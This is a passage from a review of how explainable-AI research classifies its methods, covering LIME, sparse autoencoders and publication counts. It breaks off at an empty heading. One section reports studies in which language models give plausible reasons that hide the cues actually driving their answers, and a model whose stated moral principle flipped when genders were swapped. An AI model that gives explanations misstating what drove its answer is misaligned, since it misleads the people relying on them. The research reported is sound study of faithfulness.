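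Some methods fit their assigned category poorly. The formal definition of outcome explanation requires an understandable model that mimics the black box, but five of the seven methods under that heading produce saliency masks, which only mark the important parts of an input. Grad-CAM, which makes saliency maps for image networks, is also listed under outcome explanation. Integrated Gradients is listed under inspection, although both methods use a network's gradients to show which parts of a single input mattered.

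Classifying methods by the type of black box they explain raises a similar difficulty. TREPAN, a tree-extraction method from the 1990s, sends inputs to a neural network and records the outputs, so it would work on any other model too. Guidotti and colleagues acknowledge this in a separate column but still list TREPAN under neural networks, because they reserve the label "agnostic" for methods designed for every type of black box.

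Guidotti and colleagues also left distinctions out of their taxonomy when they found too little work on them. They ask whether an investigator may query the black box at will or has only a fixed set of past decisions, and whether the investigator knows all of the model's features. Both questions would matter greatly to an outside auditor of the lender, but neither is part of the taxonomy. For the same reason, their data types are limited to tables, images and text, with no category for sequences, networks or records of movement.

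*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) later reordered the levels of this taxonomy, organizing it around types of data. The survey covers more than 60 methods by Schwalbe and Finzel's count. Its order suits readers who know what data they have but don't yet know which of the four problems they have.

### Starting from the model

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues divide their roughly 400 contributions first into transparent models and post-hoc explanations. They observe that Guidotti and colleagues make much the same distinction between transparent box design and the explanation of black boxes. Post-hoc methods then split into those that work on any model and those for particular models. The model-specific methods split again into those for deep learning and those for "shallow" models, meaning all models that do not rely on layers of artificial neurons. The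 next levels are, in order, the six families of post-hoc explanation, the particular technique and the type of data.

They wanted to give newcomers a reference work and to encourage experts in other disciplines to use AI without being put off by its lack of interpretability. The layout helps readers who already have a model, because it shows what other researchers have usually tried on models of that type. They have usually used simplification or local explanation for support vector machines, simplification or feature relevance for combinations of decision trees, and feature relevance or visualisation for image networks.

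Barredo Arrieta and colleagues add a second taxonomy for deep learning, with criteria that make sense only for neural networks. It covers explanations of individual layers, of representation vectors (the lists of numbers in which a network encodes an input) and of attention (a mechanism that gives some parts of the input more weight than others). A method for explaining deep networks can therefore appear in both taxonomies.

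Barredo Arrieta and colleagues classed a method as model-agnostic if it could work on any model, even if the paper's title or abstract mentioned only deep learning. Guidotti and colleagues went by the models the inventors had designed it for. G-REX, a rule-extraction method, therefore counts as model-agnostic in the first review and as a neural-network method in the second. For types of data, however, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues recorded only those used in the original paper, even if the method might suit others. A gap in their map for text or images may therefore mean only that the original papers used other kinds of data.

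### Sorting papers as well as methods

Vilone and Longo (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set out to organise the field's scattered knowledge and define its boundaries. They sorted about 350 articles into four clusters:

- reviews of explanation methods
- notions, meaning work on what explainability is and what makes an explanation effective
- new methods
- evaluations of methods.

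This top level classifies papers, while the schemes of Guidotti et al. and Barredo Arrieta et al. classify methods. For example, the review by Barredo Arrieta et al. fits Vilone and Longo's first cluster but has no place in a taxonomy of methods such as its own. A paper that introduces a method and tests it against others can also belong to several of Vilone and Longo's clusters. The size of each cluster therefore indicates where researchers put their effort, mostly into new methods, rather than how many kinds of explanation exist.

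At its lower levels, the scheme also classifies methods along five dimensions. *Tertiary Review on Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a later review of reviews, lists them as the stage at which the explanation arises (built into the model or post-hoc), the scope of the explanation, the type of problem, the type of input data and the format of the output.

Vilone and Longo searched Google Scholar for "explainable artificial intelligence", "explainable machine learning" and "interpretable machine learning". The searches returned several thousand results, but they judged that only the first ten pages of each search could contain relevant articles. At the standard ten results per page, that is at most 300 results in total. From these they collected almost 200 peer-reviewed publications. They then checked the reference lists of these articles, and of the relevant articles they found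 there, until nothing new appeared. Roughly 150 of the final 350 publications must have come from these reference lists.

Stopping after ten pages gives great weight to Google Scholar's ranking. The ranking changes over time, so someone who repeated the search later could start from different papers. Following references partly corrects for this, because it can lead to older work that uses other words, such as "rule extraction" or "comprehensibility". But references lead only to earlier work, so a recent paper that the first search missed stayed out if no paper in the collection had cited it yet.

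Schwalbe and Finzel note that the 53 reviews in Vilone and Longo's collection go back further than their own collection and cover more general topics. Several of the 53 are short and very specific, and have no structured taxonomy.

Vilone and Longo also excluded discussions of explanation in other disciplines, such as philosophy and psychology, and publications that had not been peer-reviewed. They left out methods that can make a model clearer but were originally designed for another purpose, such as data visualisation and feature selection.

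Requiring peer review offers some protection against unreliable work, but it delays the inclusion of new work and narrows coverage. The review by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues circulated as a preprint in 2019 and would not have qualified until its journal version came out in 2020. The rule would also exclude technical reports such as Mueller and colleagues' long literature review for DARPA, which Schwalbe and Finzel recommend to researchers. The inclusion rules also left out philosophy and psychology, which probably made the cluster of notions smaller and the share of papers on new methods larger.

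### Merging earlier reviews

Schwalbe and Finzel built their taxonomy from those in other reviews. They ran one search for taxonomies and another for general surveys, limited both to 2010–2021, and added works that their peer reviewers suggested. They considered up to 300 results per search, more than Vilone and Longo's ten pages, though two of their main search phrases returned only about 80 and 20 results. They then dropped surveys that were too narrow, lacked focus, had few citations, or were very short and repeated the same researchers' other work. Dropping surveys with few citations favours widely accepted ways of dividing the field over unusual ones.

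They collected terms from more than 70 surveys, matched the synonyms and arranged what remained in the order in which someone would build a system for explaining a model. Their taxonomy therefore has three main parts:

- Problem definition covers the model's task and how interpretable the model already is.
- Explanator properties cover the component that produces the explanations: its input, its output, its interaction with the user and any formal constraints on it.
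- Metrics cover ways of testing the explanations. Functionally grounded metrics need no human judgement, human-grounded metrics rely on people's subjective judgement, and application-grounded metrics need the complete system with its users.

This order helps practitioners write requirements. A lender planning explanations for refused applicants would first note that the task is classification and the model is a black box. It would then specify that each explanation must concern one decision and suggest a change the applicant can make. Finally, it would choose a test, perhaps of whether applicants know what to do after reading the explanation.

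Schwalbe and Finzel picked more than 50 methods as illustrations, not as a survey, and aimed for variety and recent work. The number of examples in a category therefore doesn't indicate how common that kind of method is.

A survey of surveys can also pass on a misleading description of its sources. Schwalbe and Finzel describe the survey by Guidotti and colleagues as covering model-agnostic methods for tabular data, but the main table in that survey also includes methods for images and text, and methods that work only on a particular type of model. Merging surveys also takes time. Schwalbe and Finzel reviewed surveys published up to the beginning of 2021 and submitted their article that March, and it appeared online in January 2023.

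*Tertiary Review on Explainable Artificial Intelligence* is also a survey of surveys, but it includes only systematic reviews and meta-analyses. The reviewers searched five databases and added one article by hand, which gave them 230 records. Removing duplicates left 197, screening titles and abstracts left 51, and a quality check left 40. They note that many of the articles they screened contained the right keywords but did not discuss the subject in any depth.

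The reviewers describe methods by seven characteristics. Five are Vilone and Longo's dimensions. The sixth is whether a method is model-agnostic or model-specific, which Vilone and Longo treated as a subdivision of post-hoc methods. The seventh, the type of model, comes from Guidotti and colleagues.

The result is a set of grids rather than a tree. The reviewers paired their characteristics with twelve categories of method and marked whether the 40 reviews mention any research on each pairing. They found no mention of 14 pairings, including feature graphs with numerical data, and presented these as openings for new research.

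An empty cell is only weak evidence that nobody has done the work, because the 40 reviews may have missed it. The reviewers found 27 more reviews through reference lists but didn't have time to include them in the results. Their search also dates from about December 2022, 20 months before publication. The grids are most useful as a list of possible gaps, and a researcher would still need to search the original papers before trying to fill one.

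### Following the development of an AI system

Two reviews from 2023 organise the field around the work of building an AI system. One of them, *XAIR*, is for data scientists and developers choosing among many methods. The reviewers searched Scopus, IEEE Xplore, the ACM Digital Library and other databases for surveys from 2018 to 2022. Besides "explainable" and "interpretable" artificial intelligence, they searched for "transparent" and "responsible" artificial intelligence, terms Vilone and Longo had not used. They reduced 1,327 hits to 346 by screening titles, keywords and abstracts, and then to 227 by checking quality.

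The reviewers considered the field too broad and complex for any single taxonomy to be useful in practice, so they arranged their findings by the five steps of software development: requirement analysis, design, implementation, evaluation and deployment. User needs, for example, fall under requirement analysis, and software libraries fall under implementation. This arrangement includes practical questions that a taxonomy of methods omits, but the steps alone don't distinguish one explanation method from another. About 44% of the articles concern the design of explanation methods and would still need further classification.

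In the other, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2023), Ali, Abuhmed and colleagues examined 410 articles from January 2016 to October 2022. They argue that explainability can be useful at any point in an AI system's development, and they divide the field into four axes: data explainability, model explainability, post-hoc explainability and the assessment of explanations. They formulate research questions for each axis and illustrate the subject with a model that predicts whether an employee earns more than $50,000 a year. They want developers to use the axes to find faults in the training process and to make models more robust and trustworthy.

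The first three axes follow the order of development, from the data to the model to explanations of the finished model. The fourth concerns the quality of explanations, so the scheme covers both explanation methods and ways of testing them. Schwalbe and Finzel do something similar by including metrics.

Data explainability is a new main branch. It was absent before partly because Vilone and Longo had excluded techniques for visualising data or selecting features unless their designers meant them as explanations, which removed much of what such a branch might contain. The starting date of 2016 excludes older research, including most of the 22 methods that Guidotti and colleagues list under model explanation. Many of these older methods were attempts to turn neural networks or groups of decision trees into a single tree or a set of rules.

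These reviews all separate transparent models from post-hoc explanations, but they did not arrive at this division independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests. Three of the ten researchers who wrote the 2023 review (Del Ser, Díaz-Rodríguez and Herrera) also worked on the review by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues. Guidotti is another of the ten.

### Placing LIME in each scheme

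LIME, a local surrogate method, shows how much the schemes differ. The rows for Guidotti and colleagues and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues give those reviews' own classifications of it, while the other rows apply each review's definitions.

| Review | What the scheme sorts | Where LIME belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Guidotti and colleagues | Methods | Outcome explanation, feature importance, any black box, any data |
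| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Methods | Post-hoc, model-agnostic, under both simplification and local explanation |
| Vilone and Longo | Papers, then methods | The paper under new methods; the method as post-hoc and local |
| Schwalbe and Finzel | Properties of methods and metrics | No single place: a set of properties, such as local scope and no need for the model's internals |
| *XAIR* | Steps in software development | The method under design, its software under implementation |
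| Ali and colleagues | Stages of development and assessment | Post-hoc explainability |
| *Tertiary Review on Explainable Artificial Intelligence* | Pairings of category and characteristic | Marks in several cells, shared with other methods |

The reviews describe LIME in nearly the same way. Those that use the terms call it post-hoc, local and model-agnostic, and Guidotti and colleagues convey the same with "outcome explanation" and "agnostic". The reviews differ in how narrowly they classify it. Guidotti and colleagues list only one other agnostic method for explaining outcomes, so their table leads a researcher almost directly to LIME. Ali and colleagues' main division groups LIME with every other method of explaining a finished model, and they need further levels to distinguish these methods.

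The two reviews that classify LIME put it in different categories. Guidotti and colleagues call it feature importance because it gives the user a list of features with weights. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call it simplification because it produces that list by building a simpler model, but they put SHAP, which produces the same kind of list, under feature relevance. A count of feature attribution methods based on these categories would therefore include LIME with the first review and miss it with the second.

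## Where the taxonomies disagree and what has been proposed instead

Reviewers put LIME in different categories because they ask different questions about it. In *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, Speith (2022) examined eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 that propose or discuss taxonomies and found four approaches to building a taxonomy. He chose papers he thought representative instead of searching systematically, so his review is better evidence of what kinds of disagreement exist than of how common each one is.

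### Four ways to divide the same methods

The functioning-based approach sorts methods by how they get information out of a model. A method may change the inputs slightly and record how the output changes, as LIME does. It may use the model's structure, for example by following gradients through a neural network, or combine explanations from other methods. The result-based approach sorts methods by what they return: feature importance, a surrogate model or representative examples.

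The conceptual approach describes each method along separate dimensions, mainly stage (transparent or post-hoc), scope (local or global) and model access (agnostic or specific). The mixed approach, which Speith finds in Barredo Arrieta and colleagues and three other papers, starts with stage and model access, then lists categories of different kinds side by side.

Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, finds that researchers also disagree about the purpose of explanations. They differ on what should be explained, to whom, by what means and why. Two taxonomies can therefore start from different answers to these questions.

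Even taxonomies with similar categories can contradict each other. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients both explain a network's output by comparing an input with a baseline. One taxonomy in Speith's review classifies DeepLIFT as perturbation-based and Integrated Gradients as gradient-based. Another puts DeepLIFT among methods that use the model's structure and Integrated Gradients among those that use local perturbations. Both classifications of Integrated Gradients are defensible, because it calculates gradients at a series of altered inputs, but each taxonomy allows a method only one category.

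### A scope listed beside an output

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues sort post-hoc explanations into six families, including "local explanation" and "feature relevance". An explanation can belong to both, because the first family is defined by scope and the second by type of output. For example, the refused applicant's Shapley values, 30 points for debt and 40 for the late payment, measure the relevance of features to one decision. If they are shown in a bar chart, they also belong to the visualisation family.

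Feature relevance can also be global. If the lender has equal numbers of all four kinds of applicant, the average Shapley values, 12.5 for debt and 17.5 for the late payment, describe the model as a whole. Some local explanations, such as counterfactuals, give no relevance numbers. Neither family contains the other, so making one a branch of the other wouldn't solve the problem.

Speith objects that placing such categories on one level suggests that they are mutually exclusive and equally important. He argues that LIME could plausibly belong to all four categories that the mixed taxonomies share: simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues list LIME under two families, so they don't treat the families as strictly exclusive. But they list SHAP only under feature relevance, so someone looking for local methods could miss it.

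Two of the other mixed taxonomies also wrongly leave no place for local or visual explanations among model-specific methods. Gradient methods, for example, are model-specific and often produce a heat map for a single image.

### Separate dimensions and several schemes

Speith proposes a combined taxonomy in which scope, functioning, result and output format are separate dimensions, alongside stage, model access, type of problem and type of data. A method can have more than one value in a dimension, so LIME's result can be both a surrogate model and feature relevance. Because the dimensions are separate, the applicant's Shapley values would be post-hoc, local, model-agnostic and perturbation-based at the same time, with feature relevance as their result and numbers as their output format.

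The combined taxonomy still doesn't classify counterfactuals well. Speith puts them under feature relevance, together with TCAV, which works with concepts such as stripes. He suggests separating the two with subcategories, one for features already in the input and one for features that a user defines. Counterfactuals would then share a subcategory with Shapley values because both use existing features, even though only counterfactuals show what would reverse a decision such as a refusal.

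Adding dimensions could separate the methods further, but each one makes the taxonomy harder to take in. One of the reviewed papers lists more than 30, and Speith thinks that a taxonomy with so many no longer gives a useful overview. He therefore also proposes a searchable database of classified methods, and decision trees that help people find a suitable method by answering a series of questions. An early question might be whether the AI system already exists or still has to be designed. Fields where lives are at stake could have separate trees, because some explanation methods might be unsuitable there.

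He also accepts that different people need different taxonomies. Taxonomies based on functioning help researchers invent methods by showing which techniques already exist. Those based on results help practitioners who know what kind of explanation their users need. The conceptual approach gives an overview and makes it easy to add dimensions for a particular purpose. Buchholz's argument supports this position, since different goals can justify different means.

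Speith recommends the mixed approach for newcomers because it covers so many distinctions and methods. This is his least convincing recommendation, because newcomers are least likely to notice that the categories overlap. The reasons for keeping several taxonomies don't justify overlapping categories within one of them.

### Newer schemes for particular problems

Many recent papers keep the older dimensions. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) sorts methods by scope, model access, type of explanation and timing. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) uses stage, model access and scope as three independent axes, which give eight possible combinations. Most methods used in pathology fall into the post-hoc, model-specific and local combination, so the axes, though clear, do little to help a pathologist choose among them.

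Other proposals change what is classified. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers about agents, programs that learn by acting in an environment and receiving rewards. An agent learns a policy, which determines its action in each situation. The survey classifies methods first by what they explain (the whole policy, a particular sequence of interactions or a single action) and then by how they explain it.

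This arrangement separates the target of an explanation from the technique used to produce it, which the six families of post-hoc explanation do not. It also gives a place to sequences, which are longer than one decision and shorter than a whole policy. The second question covers the distinctions between transparent and post-hoc methods and between agnostic and specific ones.

Some overlap between categories remains. If an agent's policy is a decision tree, the tree explains both the policy and each action. Saulières lists such work under policies because the tree is its main result. Another reviewer could reasonably list it under both.

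*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) classifies user studies instead of methods, to make sense of contradictory findings. In some studies, for example, counterfactuals increased people's trust in a system, while in others they only added to the mental workload. Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that such contradictions come from differences in tasks and users that researchers describe poorly.

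They selected 37 studies and classified the tasks by what people do, why they do it and who they are. The last covers people's knowledge of the subject, data analysis and AI. Subject experts, for instance, can often judge a case from the raw data, so they depend less on local explanations and more on global ones. Sorting studies afterwards can suggest why their results differ, but confirming the reason would take an experiment that varies users' expertise while keeping the task and the explanation the same.

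*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) objects that most research explains only a model's output. Its taxonomy has six components: the data, the set-up of the analysis, the learning process, the model's output, the model's quality and the channel through which people receive explanations. It also lists 112 questions that users might ask.

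For the refused loan, such a taxonomy would include questions about where the lender's records came from and how well the model performs on recent applicants, which LIME and SHAP don't address. Ali and colleagues had already included data and the assessment of explanations among their four axes, so the newer scheme extends an existing idea. Paterakis and colleagues also propose that a language model turn technical results into explanations for each audience, though someone would then have to check those explanations too.

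*GFGE* (2026) identifies a related gap in the existing categories, which describe the available methods but do not require a record of how each piece of evidence was transformed and passed from the analyst to the recipient.

### Classifying attributions by their axioms

Sarpong and Commey mathematically classify a narrower set of methods, those that divide a single prediction among its features. They consider how a method represents an absent feature, what comparison it makes and which neighbourhood it uses, as well as which path it follows from the baseline to the input and which quantity it passes back through a network. They also record which axioms, or formal requirements, each method satisfies.

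The credit formula illustrates two of these axioms. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. The refused applicant's Shapley values meet this requirement, but the plain gradient's values do not. The dummy axiom requires an attribution of zero for any feature the model never uses. Shapley values can violate this axiom when they are computed by inferring missing features from known ones, which is how debt received half the attribution in a formula that did not include it.

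This approach also makes sense of the dispute about DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients. Sarpong and Commey report that one version of DeepLIFT converges to Integrated Gradients as the steps between inputs become small. The two methods are therefore closely related, even though both taxonomies in Speith's review put them in different categories.

The axioms can't determine which method is best. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof that no attribution method can satisfy all of a certain small set of reasonable requirements, so people have to decide which ones to give up. They also cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (identical rankings would give 1). Their taxonomy can help explain such disagreements, but it leaves out counterfactuals, transparent models and mechanistic interpretability.

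### Older categories and large language models

Even the distinction between local and global explanations is harder to apply to large language models. A credit model returns one score per applicant, so a local explanation clearly concerns that score. A language model writes an answer token by token (a token is a word or part of one), so a local explanation might concern one token, one claim or the whole answer.

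Many older methods are still useful. For example, an attribution can measure the influence of each word in a prompt. In *A Taxonomy for Design and Evaluation of Prompt-Based Natural Language Explanations*, Nejadgholi, Omidyeganeh and colleagues (2025) adapted an older taxonomy, by Schwalbe and Finzel, to explanations that language models write on request. They kept versions of its three main parts but dropped the mathematical constraints, which matter little for ordinary prose. They added the audience and the goal of the explanation, because a model can easily write different versions for an auditor and a customer.

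To make the task manageable, they considered only post-hoc, model-agnostic, local explanations. They therefore excluded methods that use a model's internals, and also excluded raw reasoning traces. Both are now prominent ways of studying language models, and neither fits easily into the older categories.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's usual approach as reverse engineering, in which researchers divide a network into parts, propose what each part does and test the proposal. Neurons are the obvious parts to choose, but many respond to several unrelated things, a problem known as polysemanticity.

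A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that searches for more meaningful parts. Researchers use it as follows:

1. They run a large amount of text through the language model and record the activations (the numbers that the neurons produce) at one point in the model.
2. The autoencoder's encoder converts each set of activations, x, into a longer list of feature strengths, f. None of the strengths is negative. Here "feature" means a pattern inside the model, not an input such as debt.
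3. The decoder rebuilds the activations. Each feature has a fixed direction, and the decoder multiplies it by the feature's strength and adds up the results to get an approximation, x̂.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths in f). The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty, scaled by λ, that encourages the autoencoder to use only a few features at a time.
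5. The researchers read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give the feature a label.
6. They raise or lower the feature's strength inside the language model and check whether the output changes as the label predicts.

For example, suppose the recorded activations come from two neurons and the autoencoder has learnt three features, with directions (1, 0) for debt, (0, 1) for late payment and (0.6, 0.8) for fraud. The first neuron is polysemantic because it responds to both debt and fraud.

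For a text that produces the activations (3, 4), the decoder could use 3 units of debt and 4 of late payment, or 5 units of fraud alone. Both rebuild the activations perfectly, but the penalty is 7λ for debt and late payment and only 5λ for fraud, so training favours fraud. If the text is actually about debt and a late payment, the autoencoder has found the wrong features without any reconstruction error, which is why the sixth step matters.

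*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2024 sparse autoencoders could extract features from models with billions of parameters. It also lists known problems, including features that never become active, duplicates, single concepts that split into several features, and features that change when researchers repeat the training from a different random start. The last problem is especially hard to reconcile with the view that the features are the model's real parts.

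Researchers can start from features to study circuits. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define a circuit as a minimal part of the network, made of features linked by weights, that performs a given task. Studying circuits can reveal procedures that nobody expected. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small model that learnt modular addition, the kind of arithmetic used for hours on a clock. Researchers found that it used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves. A feature attribution could have shown that both input numbers mattered, but not how the model combined them.

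### Where mechanistic interpretability belongs

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka classify mechanistic interpretability as post-hoc and model-specific. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) instead treats it as a third approach, distinct from both transparent models and post-hoc explanations.

The first classification is accurate for sparse autoencoders, which work on a trained model and need access to its activations, but it does not fit all the work researchers include in the area. Barez and colleagues also cover ways of training networks with fewer active connections or features to make them easier to take apart. That work changes the model itself and is closer to building transparent models.

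The case for a separate category depends on what mechanistic researchers want to know. Sharkey and colleagues write that LIME and SHAP were motivated by the question of why a model made a particular decision, whereas mechanistic researchers ask how a model solves a general class of problems. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) points out that LIME and SHAP describe how outputs depend on inputs, not the internal mechanism that calculates the outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a mechanistic explanation must concern the model itself, refer to structures that really exist in it, describe causes and be open to refutation.

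These differences concern what people explain and how they test it. A third value for "stage" would express them poorly, because stage records only when the explanation comes about. Speith's separate dimensions work better, because a sparse autoencoder can be post-hoc and model-specific while another dimension records that it explains internal representations. The older deep-learning taxonomy of Barredo Arrieta and colleagues already had a place for explanations of representation vectors.

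Scope needs more adjustment because some explanations are neither local nor global. A circuit for modular addition, for example, covers more than one output but much less than everything a language model does. Saulières had the same difficulty with sequences of actions. In their taxonomy of mechanistic methods, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka use "scope" differently, to mean how much of the network researchers study, from a single neuron to a circuit. A study of one neuron has a narrow scope in their sense, even if it covers the neuron's behaviour on millions of inputs.

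### When a model explains itself

A language model can also write an account of its own reasoning. In chain-of-thought reasoning, it writes out steps before giving an answer. It can also justify an answer afterwards if asked. The labels used by Nejadgholi and colleagues (post-hoc, model-agnostic and local) suit the later justification fairly well, but not a chain of thought, which comes before the answer and can affect it.

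Schwalbe and Finzel's category of self-explaining models is the closest older match for language models that write out their steps. But their example, ProtoPNet, classifies images using the same comparisons it shows the user, while a language model's design does not ensure that its answer depends on the steps it writes.

Experiments have repeatedly found that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. *Opening the Black Box* (2026) reviews studies in which irrelevant cues, such as the order of multiple-choice options, changed a model's answers. The models then wrote logical-sounding reasons that did not mention the cue. Some models also corrected a mistake in their final answer but left it in the written reasoning.

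In other experiments, researchers cut the chain of thought short or inserted errors into it, and the answer often stayed the same. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) concludes that the answer did not depend on the written steps. The evidence supports the slightly weaker conclusion that the steps weren't necessary. A model may have several ways to reach the same answer, so it could still have used the steps when they were intact.

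The same paper gives a good reason not to expect chains of thought to be accurate by default. Training rewards them for leading to the right answer, which a model can reach without describing its own processing correctly. The paper applies this argument to natural language autoencoders too, which put a network's activations into words and are scored on how well the activations can be reconstructed from those words.

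Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found more encouraging evidence when they tested whether explanations help an observer predict a model's behaviour. They studied 18 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model made and explained yes-or-no judgements about cases from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas.

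Five other language models then predicted what the first model would decide in a similar case, with and without its explanation. The similar cases came from the same datasets and differed in at most two features. Mayne and colleagues calculated

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. If the predictors get 70% right without the explanation and 79% with it, for example, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%.

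To apply the test to the refused loan, suppose a model follows the lender's rule and explains its refusal by citing only the late payment. An observer would probably expect it to refuse someone with a late payment and no high debt, but that person scores 10 + 30 = 40, below the lender's threshold of 50, and gets the loan. An explanation that cites the combination of late payment and high debt leads to the right prediction.

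Every model's explanations helped, with gains between 11% and 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points in plain accuracy. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that gave the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. If so, "model-agnostic" is a misleading label for self-explanations. Anyone can request one without access to the model's internals, but its value depends partly on which model writes it.

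About 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve.

These results are compatible with the earlier failures because the experiments measured different things. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) defines faithfulness as accurately reflecting the causal factors behind an output, which is what the experiments with hidden cues test. Mayne and colleagues test whether explanations help predict a model's behaviour. An explanation may do this well in ordinary cases while omitting a cue that would change the answer, and it may not describe the mechanism at all. The prediction test also covers only yes-or-no judgements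 on short descriptions, which are very different from the long tasks that language models can perform.

Speith suggested adding faithfulness to the taxonomy as a separate dimension, and expected model-specific methods to do better on it because they use the model's internals. Self-explanations show why access to those internals is an unreliable guide to faithfulness. The same request for an explanation produced gains that differed more than threefold across 18 models, so a faithfulness rating would have to specify the model and the task as well as the method.

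## How fast the literature has grown and how the growth is counted

Counts of papers on explainable AI range from a few hundred a year to more than eight thousand. Most of that range comes from differences in how people count, so a growth rate means little unless the counting method is known.

### How a count is made

To count papers, reviewers choose a database and write a search string, the words a record must contain. They decide whether to search only titles or also abstracts and keywords, and they note the date of the search because databases keep adding records. They then remove duplicates. Careful reviewers also read the results and discard papers on other subjects.

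The wording of a search can greatly affect how many papers it finds. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science, a large database of scholarly publications, in spring 2025. The phrase "explainable artificial intelligence" returned 1,963 papers for 2024 and "interpretable machine learning" returned 960. "Interpretable artificial intelligence", which means nearly the same thing, returned 64.

They say a search can suffer from exclusion, when relevant papers don't use the expected words, or broadness, when the words also match papers on unrelated subjects. Their search for "mechanistic interpretability" had both problems. In Web of Science it returned only 23 papers for 2024, partly because much of this research appears on blogs and forums and many researchers who study the inside of neural networks don't use the name. In PubMed, a medical database, most results were about biological mechanisms,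 including a study of glioblastoma, a brain cancer. The ratio of 1,963 papers to 23 therefore greatly exaggerates how small mechanistic interpretability is.

The count also depends on which parts of each record are searched. *Multiplex coupling* (2026), a study of how to map research fields, searched Scopus, another large database, for titles containing "explainable artificial intelligence", "explainable AI" or "XAI". It kept only English-language journal articles and found 3,628 from 2015 to 2025. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's totals for 2022 to 2024 alone add up to 4,171. Such a title search misses even Lundberg and Lee's paper on SHAP, one of the best-known in the field, because its title uses the phrase "interpreting model predictions" instead of any of the search terms.

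Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) used a much broader search in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*. They searched titles, abstracts and keywords in Scopus for both "machine learning" and "interpretable", and found 8,097 publications for 2025. The two terms can appear separately, so the search also matches a paper that uses machine learning to predict the strength of concrete and calls its results interpretable in passing.

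Retrieval dates cause smaller differences. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues ran their search on 10 December 2019, so their 2019 figure omits papers from the last three weeks of the year and any that Scopus added later. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report that a Web of Science search for "mechanistic interpretability" on 17 April 2025 found 24 papers, but their yearly figures for the phrase add up to 35 for 2022 to 2024. They don't explain the discrepancy, which may come from a later search.

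Screening can remove most of the articles a search finds. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective* (2022) searched two databases and found 1,707 articles after removing duplicates. It excluded 1,190 based on their titles and abstracts, then kept 58 of the remaining 517 after full-text review, because it included only empirical studies on its theme.

For *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), Nauta, Trienes and colleagues searched the titles of papers from twelve major computer science conferences for words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret". They found 606 papers from 2014 to 2020. Removing workshop papers, tutorials and other companion papers left 494, of which only 361 introduced, applied or evaluated a method for explaining a machine learning model. Four in ten of the original results therefore did not belong in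 the count. Few of the large database totals have been checked in this way.

### The early curves

Vilone and Longo's review has the longest series of publication counts. Articles were sporadic in the 1970s and 1980s, the topic received some attention in the 1990s, and publication rose from 2000. They describe explainability as a recognised body of knowledge after 2010. The series counts only the roughly 350 articles they selected, and it probably misses older articles that later ones did not cite. It is a good guide to when research began but a poor measure of how fast it grew.

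Barredo Arrieta and colleagues plotted several search terms separately. Papers on interpretable AI appeared throughout the period they covered, while interest in techniques for explaining models spread among researchers only from 2017. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found a similar pattern in Web of Science, where a search for "explainable artificial intelligence" returned one paper each for 2004, 2005 and 2006, then two for 2017 and 22 for 2018.

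If their 2018 figure is comparable with the 934 they report for 2022, the count grew by an average of 155% a year over that period. Some of that growth comes from wider use of the term "explainable artificial intelligence". A paper on extracting rules from a neural network might not have used the term in 2012 but probably would in 2022. Nauta and colleagues' own series has only five papers from 2014 and three from 2015. They suggest that the subject may have been less popular then, or that its terms may not yet have been in use.

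The early reviews also disagree about whether the growth was exponential. In 2018, Adadi and Berrada reported that it was, meaning that the number of papers multiplies by about the same factor each year. Nauta and colleagues found a steady increase from 2016 with a marked jump in 2018, but no exponential growth overall. The number of papers grew exponentially at only some of the conferences they covered, such as ACL and ICML.

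The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Nauta and colleagues followed a fixed list of conferences, so they would have missed any growth in journals, at new venues or in other disciplines. Adadi and Berrada wrote when the surge was only a year or two old, and almost any steep rise can look exponential over so short a period.

### The count since 2020

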